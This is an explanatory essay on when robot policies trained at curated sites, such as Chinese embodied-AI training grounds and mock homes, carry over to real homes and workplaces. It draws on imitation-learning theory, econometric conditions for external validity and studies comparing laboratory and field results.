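# When robot policies learned at curated commercial sites work in messy real settings

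## Curated sites, real settings and what can differ between them

A robot policy is a learned program that turns what a robot senses, and any instruction, into its next movements. Companies increasingly train and test policies at sites arranged for the purpose, then sell the robots for use in homes, shops and factories that have not been arranged this way. The question is when a policy that works at the arranged sites also works in these other settings.

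*China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes how the SeeLight S1, a wheeled household robot, prepared breakfast on request in a model apartment of about 150 square metres in Wuhan. In less than eight minutes, it fetched bread from the kitchen counter, warmed some fried chicken in the microwave and put the food on the table. The robot's maker, GigaAI, had by then put a first batch of 100 into household testing.

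Suppose one of these robots has practised making breakfast only in the model apartment and now has to make it in a stranger's kitchen. The microwave opens with a button instead of a handle. The bread is in a clipped bag behind a fruit bowl. The counter is a little lower and in direct sunlight, and a cat is asleep where the plate should go. A person would hardly notice most of these differences. Any of them might make the policy fail, or none might, and we can't tell which from its success in the model apartment.

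*Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports that a San Francisco company already offers humanoid cleaning in people's homes, but the experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expected wide adoption to take years.

A curated site is a physical place where the people who train or test the robot choose or control the layout, objects, lighting or staff routines. The target settings are all the places where the robot is supposed to work after release.

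### How a robot learns a policy

The most direct way to train a robot policy is to have it copy a person. In teleoperation, someone uses controls to steer the robot through a task, such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the robot's joint positions and camera images. Each recording is called a demonstration. In training, the model receives one moment of a recording and predicts the next movement, for instance as a set of joint angles. A learning algorithm compares the prediction with what the person did and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains this method, which engineers call behavioural cloning.

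Its advantage is that it records movements the robot can make. It is expensive because every hour of data takes a robot and a person, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings is useful. The work is also dull. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

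If the cup always stands to the left of the sink in the recordings, a policy that learns by copying them can learn to reach to the left of the sink without learning to find the cup. Training doesn't correct this, because both habits produce the same movements in the recordings. Small errors also carry the robot into positions that the demonstrator never got into, and the recordings don't show how to get back from them.

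In reinforcement learning, the robot makes its own attempts. A person or a program scores each one, and the algorithm makes the movements behind high scores more likely next time. Training therefore includes the policy's own mistakes. But the method can require thousands of attempts, a reliable way to score them, and someone to reset the scene after each one, so engineers mostly run it in a computer simulation or at a site they control.

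A newer route starts from a model already trained on large amounts of images and text. Engineers train it further on a large pool of robot recordings to produce a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 is a well-known example. Engineers can then fine-tune the VLA, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of demonstrations of the task at hand. They hope the model already recognises kettles of many shapes, so that the demonstrations only need to teach it how to lift one. A company can also combine routes, for example by fine-tuning a VLA on demonstrations and then improving it by reinforcement learning.

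### Training grounds, mock homes and warehouses

Much of the public information about curated sites comes from China, where the industry calls them embodied AI training grounds ("embodied" because the AI controls a body). Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) describes rows of humanoid robots picking up water bottles, sliding trays into microwaves and scanning parcel labels, while people in motion-capture suits fold laundry nearby. Yicai Global's *China Has Over 70 Embodied AI Training Centers, Report Says* cites an industry report that counted more than 70 training grounds open in 18 provincial-level regions by the end of June 2026, including 14 in Zhejiang, and another 46 under construction or in planning. About 86 per cent of the training grounds have industrial scenarios, about 30 per cent have modules for medical rehabilitation and 25 per cent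 have modules for emergency work. Europe has at least one such site, described in the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Robots to prepare for work at ‘Europe’s largest training facility for humanoids’*.

The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics runs a facility of nearly 6,000 square metres with more than 30 scenarios and more than 150 robots (Zhang, *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*, 2026). The scenarios cover homes, shops, offices, factories, pharmaceutical work and health care (Xinhua, *In pics*, 2026). A 10,000-square-metre centre in Beijing's Shijingshan district has 16 scenarios, all full-scale replicas (Beijing municipal government, *Over 10,000 Square Meters*, 2025). A site in Cixi, a manufacturing town in Zhejiang, imitates nine local industries with 40 robots (Xinhua photo report).

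The best output figures are for the Wuhan centre described in Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026). The centre cost 200 million yuan ($29 million) and covers 12,000 square metres, with laboratory-like kitchens and bedrooms. Seventy trainers on eight-hour shifts work with 46 robots and produce about 100 hours of usable data a day. If each robot runs for one shift a day, a little over a quarter of the robot-hours yield usable data, which fits Potter's remark about waste.

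These scenario counts measure how many kinds of task a centre covers, not how many different kitchens it has. A centre with 30 scenarios may well have one kitchen, one shop shelf and one sickroom, in which case a robot that practises there meets many kinds of work but very little variety within each.

A mock home is a small curated site, such as a furnished flat or a few rooms, where a company can practise with its robots, film them and show them. Warehouses are at the other end of the scale, since the owner can rebuild the real workplace to suit the machine. In the layout developed by Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, low drive units move over a fenced floor with a grid of printed markers. They read the markers to find their position, lift standard shelf units and carry them to people at fixed stations. The curated site and the target setting are nearly the same place in such a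 warehouse, so a supplier's warehouse reliability figures may not apply to homes.

China's newest policy also uses real workplaces. In June 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the commission that supervises central state-owned firms started a campaign for "real-scene training". The notice, which 工信微报 carried in full as *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026), sets a quota of 20 priority scenarios for each of ten regions, among them Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Sichuan, and ten for each participating central state firm. Other provinces may join. Xinhua's English report differs, saying that every provincial region will name at least 20. The sites are to be working places, such as production stations or service counters, and the firms that own them should adapt them as little as possible.

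The sites are still curated, because the notice directs regions to choose places with clear needs, clear working conditions and a high degree of standardisation. It also directs them to avoid bunching scenarios of the same type, which favours many kinds of job over many examples of one job. Beijing municipal government's form for work plans, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, includes a sample entry for a factory's battery-test station, where a robot is to plug and unplug high-voltage connectors within 15 seconds, to half a millimetre, with at least 99 per cent success.

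Under the principle "validate one, deploy a batch, drive a wider field", as translated in China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*, regions and firms should install a system at similar sites once it passes its test at one. This assumes that the first result will carry over. Social scientists who study programmes for people recognise a risk in this assumption called site selection bias, which arises when the sites studied are chosen for reasons related to how well the programme works there.

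### Who pays, and why

Public money pays for much of this. The Wuhan centre is one of dozens with state funding, and its province, Hubei, has announced a 10-billion-yuan fund for humanoid robots, according to Emirates247. Under the June notice, regions and state firms are to add special funds and awards.

The official reason is a shortage of data. Language models could learn from text that was already on the internet, but nobody had systematically recorded the forces and movements of physical work. Zhang cites an estimate by the broker GF Securities that a deployable model needs at least 10 million hours of interaction data, and that the world has less than 5 per cent of that. Shared centres are supposed to spread the cost. The founder of a Hangzhou robot firm told Xinhua that the training data for a single application used to cost a company tens of millions of yuan, and Gasgoo's *Real-World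 Training! Two Departments Jointly Launch Special Campaign for Humanoid Robots* (2026) says the campaign aims to reduce duplicate building and the cost of trial and error. The manager of one centre told The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that fewer than 5 per cent of the 23,000 humanoid robots China shipped in half a year could do practical tasks on a production line. He blamed the lack of real-world data, though he has an interest in that explanation.

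There is also an industrial motive, because data centres of this kind buy robots at a time when few others do. The Wuhan centre bought dozens from the Shanghai firm AgiBot at 350,000 yuan each. Bernstein analysts cited by Emirates247 estimate that sales for data collection made up about a fifth of the more than 20,000 humanoids shipped in China in 2025, though Xinhua gives a lower total of 14,400 for the year. State-owned enterprises placed many of the other orders, according to Fortune (2026). A training ground can therefore help local industry as its founders intend even if the policies trained there transfer poorly to other settings, so the number of training grounds is not evidence that the policies transfer well.

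### What a curated site holds fixed

Centres differ, and staff can vary any of the features below on purpose. Left alone, most sites hold them roughly constant.

| Feature | At a curated site | In the target settings |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A known set, clean and intact | Any brand and shape, including the broken and the half-empty |
| Layout | The same counters, shelves and doors every day | A new plan in every building, and furniture that moves |
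| Lighting | Steady artificial light | Sun, shadow, dusk, one dim lamp |
| Camera position | The same mounting, height and angle | Knocks, repairs, a counter of another height |
| Clutter | What the task needs, plus a few chosen extras | Whatever people left there |
| People and pets | Trained staff who keep clear | Children, customers, dogs, colleagues who move things |
| Resets | Staff restore the scene after each attempt | Each attempt starts from what the last one left |
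| Wear | Short runs and quick repairs | Months of use, slack joints, dirty lenses |

Some of these differences are easy to overlook because they come from how a site is run rather than from the room itself. One is whether somebody resets the scene between attempts. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten from a tidy start will fail about one time in ten as long as somebody tidies up after each attempt. In a home, a dropped cup is still on the floor when the next task begins, so one failure can lead to another. Camera position is also easy to overlook. The policy uses camera images to choose its movements, and tilting the camera by a few degrees shifts every object in the image.

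Zhang Yufeng, who runs the robotics firm Unbounded Dynamics, said in Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* that data facilities lack "the atmosphere and complexity of actual factories and commercial settings". This gap is hardest to see when a company trains and tests in the same rooms, because a policy that depends on the lighting in a mock kitchen can still pass every test run there.

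Engineers call a difference between the situations a policy was trained or tested on and those it later meets a distribution shift. A little notation makes this more exact. Let s stand for a situation, meaning everything that bears on one attempt: the room, the objects, the light, who is about. Let r(s) be the chance that the policy completes the task in situation s. Let p(s) be how often that situation occurs at the curated site, and q(s) how often it occurs in the target settings. Then, adding up over all situations:

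success rate at the site = Σ p(s) × r(s)

success rate in the target settings = Σ q(s) × r(s)

There is a distribution shift whenever p and q differ, which in practice is always. How much harm it does depends on r. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy succeeds 95 per cent of the time on clear counters and 40 per cent on cluttered ones. The same policy would succeed about 90 per cent of the time in a mock kitchen where nine counters in ten are clear, but only about 57 per cent of the time in homes where three in ten are clear. If clutter did not affect the policy's performance, the same shift would leave its success rate unchanged.

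External validity is the degree to which a result obtained in one place and population holds in others. Here it means how well the first sum predicts the second. If the mock kitchen never had a cluttered counter, no amount of testing there would have revealed the 40 per cent figure.

### Rival strategies

The companies disagree about how to deal with this, and the notation helps to say what they disagree about.

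Those who rely on staged facilities choose p by hand and try to make it broad, as the Chinese training grounds do. The Beijing centre aims for a dataset of one million hours and sells most of its capacity to outside clients.

Others want to draw their data from q directly, by recording in real homes and workplaces. Rest of World, a news site, followed a robot from the Shenzhen company X Square Robot into a customer's flat in Beijing, where it took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing while a human housekeeper did most of the chores. The customer paid 149 yuan for three hours, and the robot's main job was to collect data. A person wearing a camera on their head can record most such data without a robot. The retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours in two years, partly from residents of the city of Suqian who film their own housework. YY Group, a facilities company, will have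 its cleaners wear recording gear on normal shifts, according to Tech Times' *YY Group Deploys Humanoid Robots to Clean Buildings* (2026). According to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026), the American company Figure also trains on recordings of human behaviour, and reports 56 per cent success in 30 unfamiliar homes with these recordings, against 9 per cent without them.

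Simulation replaces real rooms with computer models, which are easy to produce in large numbers. Engineers at the start-up Motviz wear VR goggles to train robots in simulation at a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan. The company's co-founder told Emirates247 that a breakthrough may take hundreds of millions of hours of data or far more, a quantity nobody could collect by hand. Jiang (2026) reports in *Chinese researchers tackle AI training bottleneck for household robots* that Chinese researchers have built a system that generates entire simulated homes, whereas earlier systems generated only single rooms.

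Broad pretraining targets r instead. If a model is trained on a wide enough range of images, text and recordings from many robots, its success should depend less on the particular kitchen. Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind both build models this way, and DeepMind's have shown some promise in transferring skills from one robot body to another. Open datasets also support this approach. For example, the Beijing centre's RoboMIND has more than 300,000 recorded two-armed movements from over 700 tasks.

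The remaining strategy is to keep training at each customer's site instead of relying on one policy for every place, so that the data come from the setting where the robot will work. Robotera, which makes logistics robots, takes this approach. Its co-founder Xi Yue told Yicai Global that a robot should score about 70 out of 100 before it starts work and reach 90 or more on the job. The first improvement from 70 to 90 took months, and Xi expects later ones to take weeks. But customers will not let several robots into a working site until the robots have shown some ability, so the training needed to reach 70 has to happen elsewhere.

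## Theory: the conditions under which a result carries over to another place

The sums in the previous section used the same r(s) for the curated site and the target settings, which is valid only because s includes everything that affects an attempt. In practice, a tester can record only some of these features, such as whether the counter was clear and whether the lamp was on, and treats all attempts with the same entries as one kind. Whether a result carries over then depends on which features are left out and whether the curated site has every kind of situation found in the target settings.

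Economists who study social programmes have worked out exact conditions for this.

### The two conditions

Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, considered a government that is planning a job training programme and has results only from a programme somewhere else. Each person has two possible outcomes: Y(1), their earnings with the training, and Y(0), their earnings without it. X stands for what researchers know about the person beforehand, such as schooling and past earnings. If the earlier programme assigned people to training at random, its results show the effect in that place. Predicting the effect elsewhere takes two more conditions. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, states them as follows, with D = 1 for people in the studied places and D = 0 for people in the target population:

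- External unconfoundedness: D ⊥ (Y(1) − Y(0)) | X. Among people with the same X, knowing which population someone belongs to gives no further information about how much they would gain.
- External overlap: 0 < Pr(D = 1 | X = x) < 1. Both populations contain people of every kind x. For prediction only the lower limit matters, since it ensures that every kind in the target population also occurs in the studied places.

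When both conditions hold, researchers can estimate the effect for each kind of person in the studied places, then average these estimates, weighting each by that kind's share of the target population.

The same reasoning works for robots if attempts take the place of people. Let x be a kind of situation, p(x) its share of attempts at the curated site, and q(x) its share in the target settings. Overlap means that p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. Unconfoundedness means that r(x), the success rate for kind x, is the same in both places. The success rate in the target settings is still Σ q(x) × r(x), but under these two conditions every r(x) can be measured at the curated site.

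Allcott's version of unconfoundedness requires only that the gain from treatment be the same for similar people in both places. The original version, from Hotz and colleagues, is stronger because it requires the outcomes themselves to be the same. A company that wants to quote a success rate for homes needs the stronger version, since a success rate is an outcome. The weaker version is enough for comparing two policies. If dim light in homes lowers both policies' success rates by ten percentage points, tests in a brightly lit mock kitchen will overstate both rates but still measure the difference between them correctly.

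There is also a trade-off between the two conditions. If the list of features includes the make of the kettle and the angle of the sun, attempts of the same kind will be alike, but the site will never cover most of the kinds found in homes. If the list has only "clear" and "cluttered", the site easily covers both, but a cluttered counter in a mock kitchen may be much easier to work on than one in a home.

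### A worked example

Take a policy that clears plates from a kitchen counter, with invented numbers.

| Kind of counter | Share at the curated site | Share in homes | Success at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 30% | 95% |
| Cluttered | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Never staged | 0% | 20% | Unknown |

The success rate at the site is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%. To predict the rate in homes, we keep the success rates and change the weights, which gives 0.30 × 95% + 0.50 × 60% = 58.5%. This leaves out the fifth of attempts that involve a kind of counter nobody staged, perhaps a wet one. The policy might fail on all of those attempts or on none, so the true rate in homes can be anywhere from 58.5% to 78.5%.

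Another ten thousand runs on clear and cluttered counters would make the 95% and 60% figures more precise, but this range would still be 20 points wide. Testing on staged wet counters would narrow it. So would an assumption, if the engineers have grounds for one. For example, if wet counters are at least as hard as cluttered ones, the top of the range falls to 70.5%. Hotz and colleagues suggest instead limiting the claim to the kinds of counter found in both places. The policy succeeds on about 73% of the clear and cluttered counters in homes (58.5 divided by 80). A supplier could honestly quote that figure as long as buyers also learn that it excludes one home counter in five.

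All of this still assumes unconfoundedness. Suppose staff at the site habitually straighten objects on the cluttered counters before each run so that the handles face the robot. They don't think of this as helping, and nobody records it. In homes, where nobody does this, the policy succeeds on only 40% of cluttered counters. The part of the sum that seemed safe is then 0.30 × 95% + 0.50 × 40% = 48.5%, and the range becomes 48.5% to 68.5%, so the true rate may be below the worst case calculated earlier.

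Nobody could find the error from the site's records, because they list both sorts of counter as "cluttered". Hotz and colleagues describe the same difficulty in job training, where two programmes with the same name may differ in content. One may rely on classroom teaching and the other on help with job search. Their test for this problem compares outcomes in both places, so it requires results from the second place. In the robot's case, the difference is that the site tested a policy together with a helper, while the customer is buying the policy alone.

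### One site or many

Hotz and colleagues point out that features which stay constant within a site, such as the counter height in a mock kitchen, automatically break the overlap condition. They call the influence of such features macro-effects. A thousand runs at a counter 90 centimetres high provide no direct evidence about one 80 centimetres high. With two sites, engineers can estimate success at heights between the two by assuming that it changes linearly with height, but they need more sites to test that assumption.

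Some evidence suggests that features of the place can matter more than features of the individual case. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018), in *From Local to Global*, used census data from many countries and years to repeat one natural experiment more than 100 times. The experiment measures how having first two children of the same sex affects whether a mother has a third child and whether she works. When they predicted the effect in one country and year from the others, information about the country and year reduced the error more than information about the individual women did. This is partly because they had few facts about each woman, and family size is a very different subject from robotics. Still, the result is a reason to record facts about the building as well as the objects on the counter.

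Allcott distinguishes two versions of external unconfoundedness by the number of sites involved. Applying a result from one site to another requires the treatment to have the same effect on similar people at both, which he considers rarely plausible. Applying results from many sites to many others only requires the differences between sites to average out, which they will if researchers choose the studied sites at random or nearly so. The differences may not average out if there is site selection bias, which Allcott found in trials of Opower's household energy reports.

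The Chinese principle of validating a robot at one site and then deploying a batch at similar ones depends on the single-site version of the condition. The many-site version is easier to satisfy, but building more mock flats doesn't satisfy it if the same designer furnishes them all from the same catalogue, because twenty such flats are closer to one site than to twenty.

If a company can afford only a few test sites, it matters which ones it picks. Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, studied this choice for a programme that helps migrant workers in South Asia send money home by phone. Using data from one experiment in Bangladesh, they calculated which of hundreds of possible sites for further experiments would lead to the best decisions about all the places. The best sites were fairly typical in their characteristics. A single site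 picked at random could bring almost no benefit. Picking the sites where the programme should work best, and assuming the same results elsewhere, could leave people worse off than running no new experiment. These results depend on the assumptions of an economic model, but the last one applies quite directly to robots. Success in a showcase flat or a highly standardised factory can show that a policy is able to work, but it is poor evidence of how often the policy will work elsewhere.

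### Transportability

Reweighting is the right correction for only some differences between places, and Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a method for telling which. They observe that earlier writers mostly listed what might go wrong when a result is applied elsewhere and seldom stated the conditions under which it would hold. They call a result transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new place without a new experiment, using experiments in the old place and observations of both.

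The method starts with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The researcher then marks every variable whose causes might work differently in the two places. By leaving a variable unmarked, the researcher claims that this part of the process is the same in both. The researcher applies fixed rules to the marked diagram to determine whether the result is transportable and which correction to use. If every variable is marked, the old experiments don't help.

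Their main example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results a researcher wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the researcher can do the same calculation as in the counter example, adding up the Los Angeles effects for each age group after weighting each by that group's share of New York's population.

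Now suppose that nobody recorded age, only language skill, which tends to rise with age but does not affect the treatment or its outcome. Skill scores differ between the two cities. If New Yorkers learn the language younger and the ages are the same, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by language skill would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs some correction. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so the researcher needs outside knowledge of why the scores differ.

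"Clutter" may be a label of this kind. Suppose testers measure it by counting objects, but the policy fails because one object hides another. Staff in the mock kitchen set out ten objects with gaps between them, while in a home the same ten are in a heap. Weighting by the number of objects then applies the success rate for spaced objects to heaped ones. The testers need to record how much of the plate is visible, and they need some idea of why the policy fails to know that they should.

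Sometimes the treatment itself changes the feature, as when a drug lowers a marker in the blood. A survey of people who haven't taken the drug then gives the wrong weights, because the drug will change how common each level of the marker is. A robot's actions likewise change how common each situation is. Someone could survey a thousand kitchens and find every cup on a shelf or a table, but once a robot is working there, some cups will be on the floor.

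### Situations that the robot creates

Standard machine learning theory assumes that a model's earlier answers don't affect later test cases. But a robot's movement affects what its camera sees next, so a mistake can change all the cases that follow. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses the consequences for policies that learn by copying demonstrations.

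*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how a policy's mistakes can multiply over a task, a problem called compounding error. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy chooses a wrong movement with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encounters. If mistakes were isolated, we would expect about Tε of them. But the first mistake can put the robot somewhere that no demonstration covers, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. A mistake at the first step can spoil all T steps, a mistake at the second can spoil T − 1, and so on, so the expected total can be up to T²ε. With ε at 0.1 per cent and 100 steps, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first number and quadruples the second. The growth is quadratic for some problems, so no general proof can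 give a bound that grows more slowly.

Ross and colleagues show that mistakes grow only in proportion to T if the policy has a low error rate in the situations it gets itself into, and if the demonstrator could recover from a wrong movement within a few steps. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims to produce such a policy. The current policy attempts the task, an expert says what the right movement would have been in each situation it reached, and training starts again with these answers added. They tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Using DAgger at a curated site would mean letting the robot carry on after a slip while a person supplies corrections. If the staff stop every run at the first slip and reset the scene, the recordings will lack the situations that follow a slip, which are the most important ones for training.

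Robots also have a difficulty that board games don't, because joint angles and forces vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where the effect of a small nudge dies away. The proof uses two systems that need different corrections but look the same in the demonstrations. A smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the demonstrator well will make one of the two unstable. The problem goes away if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations, which is a reason to have operators start from awkward positions as well as tidy ones.

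These are worst cases, and current policies have a partial defence called action chunking. The policy plans a short sequence of movements from one camera image and carries out some or all of it before planning again. Nearly every recent large robot policy does this, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows mathematically that chunking prevents exponential growth under some conditions, and that adding exploratory variation to the demonstrations prevents it under others.

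Chunking reduces compounding error partly because it relies on slightly old images. Lazzati and colleagues tested policies on 90 simulated tasks that chose one movement at a time but based it on a camera image from several steps earlier. These policies did as well as chunking or better, although they made just as many decisions as an ordinary policy. This is evidence against the common explanation that chunking works by leaving fewer decisions to get wrong. The experiments compared ways of running a policy on tasks for which it had demonstrations, and did not measure how fast errors build up in an unfamiliar building.

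Long tasks are hard even if one mistake doesn't make others more likely. Suppose making breakfast takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each has the same chance of success regardless of the others. At 98 per cent per step, the whole task succeeds 67 per cent of the time (0.98^20). At 95 per cent, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time. A drop of three percentage points per step between the mock kitchen and a home, which a tester could easily miss when watching single steps, therefore nearly halves the success rate for the whole task. Recovery can prevent most of these failures. If the robot can notice a failed step and try once more, with the same chance of success as before, the whole-task rates rise to 99 and 95 per cent. Tests of single steps, and tests in which staff correct mistakes between steps, don't measure either effect.

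This complicates the weights q(x), because two policies will meet different situations in the same kitchen. One remedy is to let x describe the kitchen only as the robot finds it, and to let r(x) be the chance that the robot successfully finishes the whole job from there without help. The weights then depend on the homes rather than the policy, at least for a first visit, and the spilled milk is correctly counted as part of the robot's performance.

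### Sites for training and sites for testing

A site can cover a wide enough range of situations for training without being representative enough for testing. If a cat is on the counter in one job out of 200, then 1,000 demonstrations in true proportion will include about five with a cat, which is probably too few to learn from. It makes sense to stage a hundred, because the training site doesn't need to match how often cats are on the counter in real homes.

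A test needs to match the mix of conditions in homes because its purpose is to estimate the success rate there. Suppose the policy succeeds in 95 per cent of jobs without a cat and 30 per cent of jobs with one. If a cat is present in about one home job in 200, the policy would succeed about 94.7 per cent of the time in homes. A test that reused the training mix, with a cat in every tenth run, would give 88.5 per cent. A test can just as easily overestimate success if counters are clear more often at the site than in homes.

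Testers can stage cats more often than they occur in the target settings, provided they record the results for each kind of run separately and then weight the results by the true frequencies. If they staged cats only at the true rate, they would see about one in 200 runs and learn almost nothing about how the policy handles cats. So testers need enough runs of each kind and the true frequencies, which can only come from looking at the target settings.

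In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have people watch drone flights and stop any that look unsafe. From these cases, the method calculates a region of states that should contain at least a chosen share of future failures, so a warning can sound when the drone enters it. The guarantee needs few recorded failures and holds whatever their distribution, as long as future failures come from the same distribution. The researchers therefore advise choosing starting positions and speeds that match those expected in use.

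Companies often have many recordings from a curated site and a few from real homes, and must decide how much weight to give each in training. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) analysed this choice for programs that sort inputs into two classes in *A theory of learning from different domains*. The best weighting depends on how much data there is from each place and how different the places are. With that weighting, their upper limit on the error is never higher than it is when training only on the scarce data from the target place or weighting every example equally. In tests on classifying the sentiment of texts, mixed weightings did better than these two simple rules.

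### The domain-adaptation bound

The same paper contains a well-known result that seems to offer what a robot company wants, a ceiling on errors in the target settings that requires no trials there. With high probability, the error rate in the target is no higher than the sum of four things:

- the error rate at the source, here the curated site
- a measure of how different the inputs from the two places are
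- an allowance for having only a limited sample of inputs
- λ, the combined error in both places of the single rule that does best across the two

The measure of difference includes only differences that the kind of model in use could detect, and engineers can approximate it by training a classifier to tell inputs from the two places apart. λ accounts for the possibility that the two places require different behaviour, so that no single rule would do well in both.

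In practice, the bound is rarely low enough to be useful. The policy with 88% success at the site has a 12% failure rate, which we can treat as a classifier's error rate. If the model is rich enough to distinguish every photograph of the mock kitchen from those of homes, perhaps by the wallpaper alone, the measure of difference reaches its maximum and adds 100 percentage points. The bound on the policy's failure rate is then 112%, which is uninformative because no failure rate can exceed 100%. Measuring λ also requires results from the target settings, which the company hoped to do without. Finally, the theorem is about one-off classification, whereas a robot's errors affect what it encounters next.

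In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) listed 25 published bounds of this type and found that none of the papers had calculated the full value of its own bound. They then tested four that they could calculate for modern networks, using X-rays and images of handwritten digits under favourable conditions. All four were vacuous, meaning that the ceiling they placed on the error was above 100 per cent. Some became fairly tight once the researchers used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the calculation.

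The tightest bound that Breitholtz and Johansson could calculate entirely from available data works by reweighting the source examples to match the target, much as in the counter example. It therefore needs the same two conditions. The source must contain every kind of input found in the target, and a given input must have the same correct answers in both places. They note that no statistical test can verify the second condition without answers from the target.

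## What research on people found when results left the original site

Confirming that a result carries over to a new setting requires results from both that setting and the original one. Researchers who study people have collected many such results. Psychologists and economists have compared laboratory experiments with studies of the same questions in ordinary life, and one American energy company ran the same trial at 111 sites.

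### How well laboratory results hold up

A psychology laboratory is a curated site. The experimenter chooses the room, the task and the instructions, and often recruits students as participants. In field studies, researchers study people in workplaces, schools and other places they would be anyway. Experimenters can show cause and effect more easily in a laboratory because they can hold other conditions constant, but many social scientists assume that laboratory results are less likely to apply elsewhere.

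In 1999, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman used 21 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, to compare 38 pairs of effects measured in the laboratory and in the field. The correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.73. A correlation of 1 would mean that field effects rise exactly in line with laboratory effects, and 0 would mean that there is no such relationship. They concluded that laboratory results matched field results quite well.

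Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. He went through more than 1,100 papers and found 82 meta-analyses with 217 pairs of laboratory and field effects. The correlation was almost the same, at 0.71 after he removed one outlier. But 30 of 215 effects (14 per cent) had the opposite sign in the field, so a practice that seemed to help people in the laboratory might have harmed them outside it. The results also varied a lot by subject and effect size.

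| Laboratory effects | Correlation with field effects | Opposite sign in the field |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 14% |
| Work psychology | 0.89 | 3% |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 26% |
| Large effects | 0.83 | 3% |
| Medium effects | 0.56 | 6% |
| Small effects | 0.47 | 23% |

Part of the difference between social and work psychology comes from the size of the effects they study. Fradera (2012) points out in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?* that about two thirds of the laboratory effects in social psychology were small, against 40 per cent in work psychology, and that small effects can reverse more easily than large ones. Some of the reversals may be chance, since an estimate of a small effect can have the wrong sign even when the true effect is the same. Small effects also seemed to carry over better in work psychology (0.53) than in social psychology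 (0.30), but the samples are too small to be sure of this.

The same reasoning about effect size should apply to robots. A policy that beats another by 30 percentage points in a mock kitchen will probably still be better in most homes, but a three-point lead might easily reverse.

Laboratory and field effects can be highly correlated but differ in size. If every field effect were half its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would still be 1. *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* compares 203 pairs of effects from research on work, the subject with the best record in Mitchell's table, and finds an average effect of 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.14 in the field. In Mitchell's data, the two averages were about equal (0.17), but the effects within a pair typically differed by about as much as the average effect itself (the differences had a standard deviation of 0.18).

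The right standard therefore depends on how the result will be used. Mitchell remarks that even a low correlation may justify further research on an idea, while even a high one may not justify an organisation's spending money to implement it. A robot company that uses a mock flat to choose between two prototypes is in the researcher's position, while a buyer who wants to know how many breakfasts out of a hundred the robot will get to the table is in the organisation's.

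### Scrutiny, context, stakes and selection

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, tried to explain why people behave differently in a laboratory. They concentrated on experiments in which participants divide real money with strangers, which economists use to measure generosity, trust and fairness. In their model, a person i who chooses an action a gets a total benefit, or utility, of

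U_i(a, v, n, s) = M_i(a, v, n, s) + W_i(a, v)

W is the benefit from the money, which depends on the stakes, v. M is the moral cost or benefit of the action, which depends on v, the strength of the social norms against the action (n) and how closely other people are watching (s). In a laboratory, s is high because an experimenter records every choice, and v is usually low. Both conditions should make people look more generous than they are elsewhere.

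The best evidence for this comes from List's study of sports card dealers. He first brought experienced dealers into a laboratory, where buyers offered them various prices and a professional later graded the cards they handed over. Dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although the rules did not require it. List then gave buyers similar instructions and sent them to dealers at a card show, without telling the dealers about the experiment. The link between price and quality mostly disappeared, remaining only where the buyer could have the card's quality checked and might come back for more. The goods and the profession were the same in both places, so the dealers' apparent fairness seems to have depended largely on whether anyone could find out that they had handed over a poor card.

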